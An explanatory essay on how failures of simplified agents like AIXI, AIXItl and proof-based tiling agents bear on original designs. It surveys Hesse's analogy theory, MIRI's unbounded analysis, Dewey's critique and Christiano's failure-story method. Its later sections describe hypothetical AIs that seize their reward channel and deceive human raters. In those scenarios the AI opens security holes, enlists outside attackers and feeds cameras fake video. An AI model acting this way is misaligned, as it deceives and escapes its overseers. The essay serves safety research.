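# When a failure in a simplified agent design counts against the design itself

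## What a toy counterexample is and what it can refute

An idealised agent is a mathematical description of something that observes its surroundings, forms beliefs and chooses actions. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend, study such agents because it is much easier to prove things about them than about working software. In much of this work, someone proposes a *design*, which is a way for an agent to form beliefs and choose actions, and argues that it has some desirable property. Someone else then invents a *toy counterexample*, which is a small problem, perhaps with only two available actions, in which the agent does something its proposer said it would not do.

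Full agent designs are hard to reason about, so critics often base a counterexample on a *variant*, a version of the proposed design that they have simplified or altered in some stated respect. When the variant fails, they conclude that the original design has a problem too, and sometimes they are right. A failure *transfers* when its occurrence in the variant gives good reason to expect it in the original, but it is hard to tell when a failure transfers.

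A toy problem can refute something only because proposers tend to make general claims. They may say that an agent earns about as much as any agent could, whatever world it is in, that it lets its operators switch it off whenever they choose, or that it reasons soundly about its own decisions. Such claims cover every situation of some kind, so one situation of that kind in which the agent does otherwise makes the claim false, even if the situation is silly or will never occur. A claim about what the agent does on average is much harder to refute with a single case.

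### Agents, rewards and AIXI

Much of the vocabulary comes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, whose *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. At each step the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every history of actions and observations. The agent's task is to collect the largest possible sum of rewards up to some final step, and the number of steps that count is its *horizon*. If the agent knows its environment exactly, it can in principle find the best policy by trying them all, and Hutter remarks that this assumption "has trivialized everything".

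An agent that doesn't know its environment needs a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before it has observed anything. Hutter's agent AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs: each extra bit of program length halves the weight. As observations come in, AIXI drops the programs that contradict them. At step $k$, with a horizon that ends at step $m$, it scores each policy $p$ by

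$$V(p) = \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)} \left( r_k^{pq} + \dots + r_m^{pq} \right)$$

Here $q$ runs over the programs that agree with the history so far, $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits, and $r_i^{pq}$ is the reward at step $i$ when policy $p$ meets environment $q$. $V(p)$ is the expected future reward times a constant factor, which does not affect the ranking of policies. AIXI takes the next action of the policy with the highest $V(p)$.

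No computer can run AIXI. Hutter notes that an algorithm exists whose output eventually settles on AIXI's action, but nobody watching it could be sure that it had settled. He therefore defined a computable variant, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that need at most $t$ computing steps per turn. Each program must output a suggested action and an estimate of its future reward. AIXItl admits a program only if a proof below a set length shows that the program never overestimates the expected reward as defined by AIXI's formula. On every turn, AIXItl runs all the admitted programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. The computing time per turn is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, and $2^l$ is already about $10^{30}$ for programs of 100 bits.

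AIXItl has less memory than AIXI, and it also chooses actions differently. AIXI averages over environments, whereas AIXItl chooses among programs by the estimates that come with proofs.

### What one invented problem did to a claim about AIXI

Hutter's main claim was that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". One natural reading of this phrase is that AIXI does nearly as well, in every environment, as an agent built with full knowledge of that environment. Hutter himself refuted this reading with a problem he called HeavenHell, which has two possible environments. In one, an agent that starts with action 1 gets a reward of 1 at every step, and an agent that starts with action 0 never gets any. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that knows which environment it is in collects a total reward of $m$ over $m$ steps. An agent that doesn't know must still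 choose a first action, and whichever it chooses, it will never get any reward in one of the two environments.

HeavenHell is a tiny and absurd problem, but it completely refutes the claim. It doesn't show that AIXI is worse than other agents, because the same argument applies to every agent that starts out ignorant of its environment. Hutter concluded that the claim was too strong and suggested counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward. By that measure, the agent makes only one error in HeavenHell. The example doesn't refute a different claim, spelled out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), that no other agent achieves higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. Expected reward is an average over environments, so AIXI can fail disastrously in one of them and still have the highest average.

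But narrowing a claim until it survives counterexamples can leave it with little content. Hutter also cited a proof that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed that every policy has this property when the environments are all the computable ones. The theorem is true, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that repeats the same action forever. The statement in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI "would be able to learn any learnable task" may have a similar problem. HeavenHell doesn't refute that statement, since no agent can learn anything there in time to use it. But the statement has content only if "learnable" means something other than "learnable by AIXI".

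### Three routes from the variant to the original

HeavenHell concerns AIXI directly. When a failure occurs in a variant of AIXI, the critic needs a further reason to count it against AIXI itself, and there are three good ones.

A simplified agent can refute a general claim that covers it. One such claim is that an agent which acts only on valid proofs about its own situation will choose the better of two options. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, describes a simple agent of this kind that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. The agent looks for a proof that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 0. If it finds one it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove concerning its own proofs, guarantees that the agent will find such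 a proof given enough time. The proof is valid, and its conclusion is true because the agent never takes the ten and, in standard logic, any "if" statement with a false first half is true. So the general claim is false. This does not by itself refute a more elaborate proof-based design, which might avoid the trap, but its proposers can no longer cite the general claim in its favour and will need a new argument if that was their only one.

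A second possibility is that the original could succeed only if the variant did. The variant's failure then implies the original's, even if the two designs look very different. Suppose someone proposes a program within AIXItl's limits on length and time, with a short enough proof that it never overestimates. AIXItl has that program among its candidates and always takes the highest estimate, so its own estimate is never lower than the proposed program's. If AIXItl can justify no estimate above 3 in some situation, neither can the proposed program. This inference holds only for justified estimates. Hutter grants that a program might act well and yet need an unreasonably long time to justify its actions, and AIXItl's failure is not evidence against such a program. An argument of this kind works only if "success" means the same thing for both designs.

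Finally, both designs may share the feature that causes the failure. The critic then has to find the step that produces the bad action, show that the original also contains it, and check that nothing else in the original blocks it. If the argument for the failure uses only features that the original also has, the same argument proves that the original fails. Otherwise, the case against the original may be stronger or weaker, but it is not a proof.

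The forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a case where this check comes out negative. The agent sees the hash of a string, a kind of scrambled fingerprint, but not the string. The post argues, without a full proof, that AIXI would usually learn the right response. AIXItl has a problem because its programs need *provable* lower bounds on expected reward, and it cannot be certain from the hash alone that any string with that hash exists. If the argument is right, AIXItl fails because it requires proof. AIXI has no such requirement, so the failure gives no reason to expect AIXI to fail too, even though AIXItl is its closest computable relative and the same person designed both.

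### Why resemblance alone is weaker

When a variant fails, its close similarity to the original is not enough to show that the original probably fails too. The philosopher Mary Hesse explained what such arguments are missing in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, in which someone wonders whether there are humans on the moon and compares what is known about the moon and the Earth. Both are spherical, and known similarities like this make up the *positive analogy*. The Earth has an atmosphere and the moon has none, and known differences like this make up the *negative analogy*. The Earth has humans, and whether the moon has them is the open question. Features of the familiar case that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the other case make up the *neutral analogy*.

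A failure that critics have found in a variant but haven't yet looked for in the original starts out in the neutral analogy. Counting similarities between the two designs doesn't show that the original shares the failure. Hesse required that the known similarities be causally related to the feature in question, and that the second case not be known to lack any essential feature of the familiar one. The argument that the moon supports life because it resembles the earth fails the second condition, since the moon lacks air and being round doesn't make up for that.

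The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a more extreme case from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Being the same colour, for swans, and being the same length, for line segments, follow the same formal rules: everything matches itself, matching runs both ways, and two things that match a third match each other. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody should infer that line segments of the same length do. The entry adds that nobody has produced an acceptable general rule for valid inference by analogy. Even good analogies can fail when extended. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which fitted hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

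Hesse's causal requirement needs some adjustment before it fits agent designs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, taken literally, the requirement would exclude analogies in mathematics, where nothing causes anything. An idealised agent is a mathematical object, so the same objection applies. The natural substitute is to ask which premises about the agent are used to derive the failure. A resemblance that leaves this question unanswered can still make the failure worth looking for in the original design, but it doesn't show that the failure is likely there.

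### Two failures of one short-sighted agent

An agent that maximises only the reward at the current step will refuse to give up 1 unit of reward now for 10 at the next step, because it compares the loss of 1 with the 0 it gets by doing nothing. An otherwise identical agent that counts ten steps computes $-1 + 10 = 9$, which beats 0, and accepts. The first agent's refusal is therefore due to its one-step horizon, and isn't evidence that reward maximisers in general pass up profitable investments.

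Next, suppose both agents have a button. Pressing it once registers a reward of 20 at the current step and at every later one. Both agents know this, and nothing else in their world ever gives a reward of more than 10 in a step. Their designers wanted the reward to track some useful work that the button does not do.

| | One-step agent | Ten-step agent |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises registered reward | yes | yes |
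| Steps it counts | 1 | 10 |
| Value of paying 1 now for 10 next step | −1 | 9 |
| Value of pressing the button | 20 | 200 |
| Most it could get without the button | 10 | 100 |

Both agents press. An even longer horizon would not change this, because each step of delay loses at least 10, which no later step recovers.

Of the one-step agent's two failures, only pressing the button transfers to the ten-step agent. Pressing the button depends on maximising registered reward, which both agents do, so it belongs to what Hesse calls the positive analogy. The refusal to invest depends on the horizon, which differs between the agents and so belongs to the negative analogy. Whether the one-step agent is a good model of the ten-step agent therefore depends on which failure is being studied. The refusal does refute the blanket statement that every reward maximiser accepts profitable investments, since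 the one-step agent is a reward maximiser, but it gives the ten-step agent's designers no reason to worry.

Longer horizons can also cause failures. Hutter describes an agent that earns $l$ days of holiday for every $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, where only the holidays carry reward. With a lifetime of $m$ days, the best plan is to work for roughly the first $\sqrt{m}$ days and then rest. The initial period of work grows with the lifetime, and in the limit of an infinite lifetime the agent works forever and receives no reward. Inferring from this that agents with finite lifetimes never rest would be the investment mistake in reverse.

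Ring and Orseau give a more formal version of the button in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, where an agent patterned closely on AIXI can alter its own inputs at will through a "delusion box". Simple arithmetic shows that the two agents above pursue reward in this way, so a designer who wants a different outcome has to change what the agent maximises or keep the button out of its reach. Whether trained systems do the same is a separate, empirical question.

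### Four positions

Researchers disagree about how much weight a failure in a simplified agent deserves. Some hold that agents with unlimited computing power are the right place to look for failures, because anyone who cannot say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing does not yet understand it. Others would reject an alignment proposal as soon as someone describes one plausible scenario in which it fails, and would leave the proposer to change the design or show that the scenario cannot happen. Defenders of AIXI reply that a failure must be proved for AIXI itself, and that an informal scenario or a proof about a relative such as AIXItl is not enough. Sceptics of the method think that theorems about ideal agents, whether favourable or damning, reveal too little about the systems engineers build to decide whether a proposal is safe.

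## The case for studying agents with unlimited computing power

The best-known advocates of studying agents with unlimited computing power are Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research non-profit he co-founded. In *Unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky defines an *unbounded solution* as a program that would solve a problem on an impossibly large computer, and a *bounded solution* as one that would solve it on a real computer. He argues that people who can't state even an unbounded solution are confused about what the problem requires, and that faster computers won't resolve that confusion.

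### Chess before and after the search tree

Yudkowsky's main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from the position and the opponent is free to choose any legal move.

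In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play chess perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, then works backwards from the results, assuming that each side always picks its best move. The tree of moves is finite, because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no physical computer could search it all. Shannon also considered programs that search only part of the way down the tree and score the positions they reach, for instance by counting pieces. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, in 1997. This took new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that can't change the choice of move.

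Poe was missing the idea that a fixed procedure can play against an opponent who chooses freely, because it can consider every move the opponent might make. Better gears would not have helped him. Yudkowsky adds that Deep Blue's code would have taught Poe less than Shannon's outline, because the code was much more complicated.

Another of Yudkowsky's reasons for the method is that when an agent is completely specified, its defenders can't escape a criticism by saying they meant something else. He calls AIXI a watershed because critics could show exactly why it would try to seize control of its own reward channel. He also suggests that very capable agents may be less idiosyncratic than weak ones. Early chess programs had odd habits that came from their particular algorithms, whereas modern ones seem to human onlookers to simply play good moves. Finally, he thought that current algorithms were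 poor models of some things advanced AI might do, such as reasoning about its own redesign. That last reason is now dated, and a reader notes under the essay that "current" there refers to a decade ago.

The chess story shows how an unbounded solution can clear up a confusion, but it isn't a case where the failure of an unbounded program exposed a flaw in a bounded one. A critic who wants to reject a design because its idealised version fails needs an example of that kind.

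### How far the inference reaches

A program that solves a problem within strict limits on time and memory would also solve it on a computer without limits. So if no program can solve a problem with unlimited computing power, no program can solve it with less. This inference requires that *every* program fail, and the failure of one unbounded program is much weaker evidence. A program that searches Shannon's entire tree but ranks draws above wins will pass up wins however powerful its computer, but that isn't evidence of a flaw in Deep Blue. A solution may also exist even though nobody has found it, as a chess-playing program did when Poe couldn't think of one.

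The inference also assumes that the idealised problem is no harder than the real one. Yudkowsky distinguishes unlimited computing power from other unrealistic assumptions that often accompany it, such as that the agent knows its environment perfectly or that the world doesn't change while the agent thinks. These assumptions mostly make the agent's task easier, so if the task still looks impossible, the real one probably does too. But an idealisation can also make the task harder, for example if the agent must prove what a real agent would accept on good evidence.

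Extra computing power can make an agent fail where a more limited one would succeed. The agent in *Embedded Agency* that chooses between five and ten dollars finds its misleading proof only if it searches for long enough. With a very short time limit, it would find nothing and take the ten.

Nate Soares of MIRI defends a looser inference. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three MIRI papers, and one of them doubted that logical obstacles matter to real agents, which will mostly rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that if the heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work very well either. This is plausible when the heuristics get close to the ideal in the situation where the ideal fails. The five-and-ten agent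 shows why that condition matters. It does well while it is a poor approximation and starts to fail when it has enough computing power to be a good one, so its success at low power should not much reassure a designer who plans to give it more.

### The tiling problem

MIRI's main example of an unbounded problem concerns an agent that can build its own successor. The agent should be willing to build a successor that shares its goals, and that successor should be willing to do the same, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studied this problem for agents that reason by formal proof.

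Suppose the first agent acts only when it has proved, in some formal system $T$, that the action will achieve its goal $G$. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule. It can't work out in advance what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will take an action $b$ only after proving in $T$ that $b$ achieves $G$. To approve the successor, it needs to conclude that $b$ really will achieve $G$:

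$$T \text{ proves that } b \text{ achieves } G \;\Rightarrow\; b \text{ achieves } G$$

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can prove the step only for actions it can already prove to be good. The first agent therefore cannot trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It can trust one that uses a weaker system, but that successor will need a still weaker one for its own successor, and so on.

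One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers suggested starting agents with enough extra axioms for any finite number of generations. Soares answered that this helps "in a sense" but treats only the symptom. MIRI wanted to know why the best existing models of abstract reasoning can't handle reasoning about themselves, and had no plans to run such agents.

Yudkowsky admits in *Unbounded analysis* that the obstacle may well be an artefact of the logical setup, in which case it might not affect agents that don't insist on proof. He challenges anyone who thinks so, "Okay, show me how probabilistic reasoning resolves the problem, then."

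Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gives an informal answer in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. He describes an agent that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do. When it considers building a successor, it has to estimate how well the world will go if that successor exists. This is one more quantity to estimate, and there is no reason to expect its estimate to be systematically wrong. Christiano adds that people trust themselves, to the extent that they do, because they have seen how reliable they are, not because of an axiom.

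Supporters of the formal approach have replied that an agent which rewrites itself many times needs near certainty that each rewrite will preserve its goals. The arithmetic supports this if the number of changes is large. If each change independently preserves the agent's goals with probability 0.999, ten changes preserve them with probability about 0.99, but ten thousand almost certainly don't. Christiano thinks the relevant number is in the tens, because ten improvements of 30% each already make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then the AI doing the design work has made the earlier effort obsolete. He also expects failures to be highly correlated, so that multiplying probabilities exaggerates the danger.

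### Who has to show what

Theorems have since partly answered the challenge. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the logical obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoners. Armstrong didn't prove that such reasoners would trust their successors. The paper sketches proofs that some of them would, using *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything.

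In one version of this theory, the agent picks a complete policy in a single calculation. Such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, as long as its payoff depends only on its behaviour, not on the code that produces it. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because everything happens in one calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee.

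The other version, which chooses each action separately, also has a weakness. Suppose an agent must choose twice between a red and a green button, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets \$10 for green both times, \$5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes that its other choice is red with probability $q$, then red is worth $5q$ dollars and green $10(1-q)$, so it presses red whenever $q$ is above two thirds. It can end up with \$5 when \$10 was available, and it has an incentive to rewrite itself into the version that plans both choices together.

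To prove that the second type of agent won't want to rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it faces no coordination problems like this one. They also assume that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation, a restriction they call severe. And the agent must be able to judge how good a later choice will be without knowing what the choice is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of research notes, relaxes this last assumption. If the agent's judgement is off by at most $\varepsilon$, no self-modification looks better to it by more than $\varepsilon$.

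The original obstacle therefore doesn't transfer to these probabilistic agents, but some of them still have reasons to rewrite themselves, as the two buttons show. The obstacle may not affect all agents that reason by proof, either. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) reports that basic tiling seems to work if the agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly.

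It was partly fair to ask the critics for a solution. Anyone who says that researchers already understand how probabilistic agents can trust their successors should be able to explain how, and trying to explain it revealed assumptions that nobody had spelled out. But the lack of an explanation is not evidence that such agents will fail, and the two sides were closer on this point than the challenge suggests. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers wrote that the obstacle is probably not an issue for probabilistic reasoners who judge their own reliability as humans do. Soares agreed with most of the assessment, noting that humans more or less trust themselves most of the time.

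### Pitfalls that the advocates list

Nobody can run an unbounded program, so mistakes that a test would expose can go unnoticed. *Unbounded analysis* describes two such mistakes, one of which is to simplify away the confusing part of the problem. For example, an agent that could simulate its successor exactly would have no trouble deciding whether to build it, but it would have to be larger than the successor, so each generation would be weaker than the last. This solution leaves out the hard part, which is trusting a successor whose actions the agent can't predict. Yudkowsky recommends turning whatever the solution left out into a new requirement and trying again.

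The other mistake is to hide the confusing part in a *residual term*. AIXI's design assumes that nothing the agent does can damage its own hardware. Someone might try to remove this limitation by adding a term to the agent's expected reward for "the value of all effects on the agent itself", without saying how to calculate that term. Nobody could program the resulting formula, even though it looks complete. Yudkowsky says that a warning sign of both mistakes is that the paper was very easy to write.

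These mistakes make a proposed solution look better than it is. Yudkowsky says much less about the opposite mistake, in which the idealisation creates a failure that the real problem doesn't contain, although what he admits about the tiling problem may be an example. In an email that Soares published with his comments, Yudkowsky also wrote that most of the benefit of this research comes from posing problems clearly and from the simple core of a solution, and that "complicated aspects will not carry over to real AIs later".

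### Dewey's assessment

MIRI's programme to find a principled description of how an agent should reason and decide became known as *highly reliable agent design*. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) call it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

One objection from the 2016 reviews was that MIRI's standards of good reasoning do not measure safety. An agent that never notices some pattern can be safe if it knows how uncertain it is, while an agent that would correct all its errors given unlimited time can be dangerously overconfident when time is short. So an idealised agent's failure to reason perfectly is not necessarily a safety problem, even if the failure transfers. Soares accepted the general point and said the aim was to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, not to reach perfection.

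Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a longer assessment in 2017. He agreed that AIXI and similar theories are unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system if they don't know anything about its workings that makes them confident it is aligned. But he saw only about a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's research would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% when he allowed for other research. He thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve.

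Dewey's main reason for doubting the research was that he knew of no case where a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it. He also thought it plausible, though he had not gathered evidence, that practical approximations would lose most of the ideal's good properties. If so, they could presumably lose some of its failures too, which would weaken Soares's argument about heuristics. Dewey also doubted the research because few AI researchers supported it. He conceded that such evidence can mislead, because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he thought highly of.

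Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, and that the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better shows what basic theory can do for engineers. He also said that MIRI expects a better general understanding of reasoning to help with many kinds of failure, and does not usually pick a research problem to prevent one particular disaster. On this view, an idealised agent's failure shows that researchers are missing something, whether or not any particular system would fail in the same way.

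Another defence concerns how to spread research effort. In *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a forum discussion of the assessment, the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argues that MIRI's work is useful because it rests on a combination of assumptions that no other group explores. Dewey favoured some funding, partly because few others would pay for the work. Such neglect is a good reason to fund research that will probably not succeed, but it doesn't bear on whether to reject a design because a related one failed.

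### Whether agent foundations is mathematics or science

The argument resumed in August 2025, when Alex Altair published *Agent foundations*, a post about the field that studies agents in this abstract way. Altair described the field as not quite mathematics and not quite science, because it uses mathematical methods to understand something in the real world. He said he could hardly imagine how an experiment would help with his current work, since powerful agents did not yet exist and existing models did not show what he wanted to understand. He compared his work to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing developed in 1936 without experiments and which applies to every kind of computer.

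Commenters pointed out that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics and worked on actual machines only later. A bigger weakness in the comparison is that the tiling obstacle affects only agents that look for a certain kind of proof, whereas Turing's results about what computers can't do cover every possible program and so apply to every real computer.

An anonymous critic replied to Altair that most elegant mathematics never has any practical use, and that people remember the exceptions. The critic added that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. Humans and current AI models are both at least partly agents, the critic argued, and a theory that explains nothing about either gives little reason for confidence about the first very powerful systems. Another commenter, aysja, objected that thought experiments and mathematics have produced many central ideas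 in science, including relativity and information theory. The critic answered that those theories became reliable because scientists later tested them.

Altair then narrowed his claim, writing that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality and intends to apply his theory once he has one, but that after more than three years he has nothing definite enough to test. Nate Showell, who had compared the field to string theory, said that the field's persistent failure to connect idealised models with real systems made him doubt that the models were relevant. As a counterexample, Cole Wyeth said he had predicted that language models would approximate AIXI's kind of prediction reasonably well without special training, and that they apparently did, although he called the evidence "very loose".

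Richard Ngo, whose earlier scepticism the critic had quoted, wrote that he had changed his mind and now thinks researchers should treat such subjects much more like physics. Mateusz Bagiński suggested that a theory of agents might turn out like the theory of computation or like the study of complex systems, where people can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour.

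## The case for ruling out a proposal on one plausible failure story

Paul Christiano doubted that the tiling obstacle would matter to agents that estimate instead of proving, but he sets a much harsher test for alignment proposals, including his own. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between thinking of an algorithm that might produce an aligned AI and trying to tell a plausible story about how it fails. If the story still makes sense after he fills in more detail, he drops or changes the algorithm.

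Most of his stories end in what he calls *egregious misalignment*, where an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He also rejects algorithms that are *uncompetitive*, meaning roughly that an AI built with them would cost much more or do much less than one built without them. Without this second requirement, a proposal could pass the test by producing an AI that does nothing.

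### Why one story is enough

Christiano wants an algorithm $a$ with this property:

$$\text{for every plausible world } w,\quad a \text{ is safe and competitive in } w$$

A "world" here includes whatever the AI has learned and how it reasons. As with the general claims about AIXI, one counterexample is enough.

A critic who uses AIXItl against AIXI has changed the design and must show that the change doesn't matter. Christiano instead keeps the algorithm as it is and simplifies the situation it faces. If that situation is plausible, the algorithm already has to handle it, so Christiano doesn't need to show that the failure carries over from one design to another. The algorithm's builder can still reply that the situation could never arise.

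A plausible failure story does not show that the algorithm will probably fail. Christiano says the failure in his first example is "pretty likely eventually, but it's far from certain", and that this is enough for him to look for something better.

He holds proposals to this standard partly because most safety techniques depend on what neural networks learn, which nobody can yet predict, and he would like one that works whatever they learn. The standard also makes research faster, because it is easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will behave in practice. In 2021 he put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%.

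### Three proposals and their stories

Christiano's first example is training by human feedback. An AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI searches for the plan with the highest predicted rating. In the failure story, the AI's model of the world is better than the raters'. Under some plans, the AI would gain influence by means that no rater could recognise and use it to feed the cameras a fiction. The fiction looks better than any real outcome, so the search selects one of these plans. Christiano tests the story by making it more specific. For example, the AI might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody understands, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. He finds nothing in the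 story that contradicts what he knows about the world.

A natural fix is to train AI assistants to help people judge the plans. *Iterated amplification* breaks a hard question into pieces that assistants can answer. But suppose the AI found its model of physics by gradient descent, the standard training method, which improves a network through a huge number of small adjustments. The search might be too complex for the assistants to repeat and its intermediate results too numerous for them to memorise, so nobody could divide the work into pieces. The resulting model also predicts events off camera, such as what code a computer is running. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind their competitors. If they do use it, they can't check the off-camera events, and the AI may again choose a plan that fakes the video.

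*Imitative generalization* tries to avoid this by searching only among models that people can understand, perhaps with help from assistants. It looks for one that people find plausible and can use to predict the videos. People who understood such a model could use it to tell whether someone had tampered with a camera.

Christiano's story against this proposal is deliberately exotic. The AI models the world as atoms and predicts everything else, including human behaviour, by simulating them. The simulated atoms include those of the computer that stores the videos, and the video data is easy to read off them. Any model that predicts the videos must contain the facts about atoms and the rule for reading off the data, but it doesn't have to specify which atoms make up a person or a diamond. Adding that information would make the model more complicated, which lowers its prior probability, without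 improving its predictions. Under a prior like AIXI's, an extra 100 bits would reduce the model's weight by a factor of $2^{100}$. The search therefore leaves the information out, and people get a model that predicts the videos perfectly but that they can't use to find out whether the diamond is safe.

Christiano found that this story was impossible. The computer running the simulation is part of the world it simulates, and it can't track all of its own atoms because it needs many atoms to store the state of one. The story can't leave the computer out either, because the AI reads the video data from that computer.

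Christiano then repaired the story. A real AI has to treat some of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts might be lower-level than ours, or simpler but alien. A dictionary translating those concepts into ours would still add length without improving the predictions, so the search would still omit it. He concluded that this could actually happen, and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

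Both versions of the failure story depend on the premise that the best predictive model doesn't contain human concepts. The simulation of atoms was just an extreme way of making that premise true, so the proof that no computer could run one did not remove the objection to the proposal. In a model made only of atoms, human concepts are missing by construction, but in the repaired story Christiano has to assume that they are missing. "Diamond" and "camera" are useful shortcuts for anyone with limited computing power, so an AI might well learn something close to them. The repaired story refutes a claim about every plausible world as well as the original did, but it is weaker evidence about what a real AI would learn.

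One reader asked why people wouldn't notice that their new model doesn't include diamonds and have the AI search for another. They might, and that could prevent the deception. But if the only models that include diamonds predict much less accurately, the proposal fails because it is uncompetitive.

### How low the bar for "plausible" can go

In the comments on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked when a story is good enough to justify rejecting an algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. Shah then offered a story that seems to work against any algorithm. The designers overlook some circumstance, the AI learns a rule of thumb that works in all the circumstances they considered, and the rule leads to disaster when the overlooked one occurs.

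If this were enough, the method would reject every proposal and couldn't help anyone choose between them. Christiano answers that it is only a starting point. The critic has to say what the rule of thumb is, what the circumstance is, and why the combination makes the AI kill people. Since nobody can specify a whole neural network in this way, Christiano adds details a limited number of times and then decides whether the story still seems possible. He agreed with Shah that this takes judgement. Shah did not object to the method, but did not think he could apply it himself.

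If a failure story depends on something that designers could reasonably rule out, Christiano may save the proposal by adding an explicit assumption about the world and discarding every story that violates it. If he has a story against each algorithm and no new ideas, he tries to combine the stories into an argument that alignment is impossible in the worst case. He would also count a convincing impossibility argument as a success. Computer scientists similarly alternate between looking for an algorithm and looking for a proof that none exists.

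In practice, Christiano did not drop proposals as quickly as the rule suggests. Shah recalled that critics of iterated amplification raised a version of the second story around 2016, when they asked how people who each know only one language could supervise a translation. Until mid-2017, Christiano still thought the approach might work without too many big changes. He remarked that there is no clear line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm.

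### Simple and complex reasoning

The AIs in these stories simulate physics or draw logical deductions from a list of axioms. Real neural networks are much messier, and Christiano expects them to stay that way. But he thinks powerful networks will probably still take many steps that resemble making deductions, updating on evidence, or modelling physics. He also doubts that a technique that fails for simple reasoning will work for complex reasoning, because he knows of no proposal that relies on complexity to work.

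He supports this by observing that a bigger, messier model is more likely to have *some* part with a given desirable property, but less likely to have that property in *every* part. Suppose each part has the property independently with probability 0.9. A model with 10 parts has it in every part with probability 0.35, and a model with 100 parts almost never does, although both almost certainly have it in at least one.

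Whether Christiano's claim holds depends on what a technique needs. If the technique must make every part of the AI's reasoning trustworthy, a failure on a simple model is strong evidence of failure on a complex one. But a technique might need only one reliable sign of deception somewhere in the network. A simple model might contain no such sign while a more complex one contains several, in which case the simplification would have caused the failure. Christiano's remark that no proposal relies on complexity covered only the proposals he had seen by 2021, so each new one needs to be checked.

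He grants that the opposite mistake is more likely, since a technique could easily work for simple reasoning and fail for complex reasoning. He allows for this by testing a proposal on simple cases first and moving on to harder ones once it passes.

### The builder and the breaker

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned Christiano's method into a game between a *builder* and a *breaker*. The builder proposes a way to train an AI, and the breaker describes a possible case in which it might go wrong. The builder then says what the AI should learn in that case, and the breaker describes something bad that it might learn instead. The builder can challenge the case as implausible and ask for more detail. If the challenge succeeds, the breaker must find another case. Otherwise, the builder must find another proposal.

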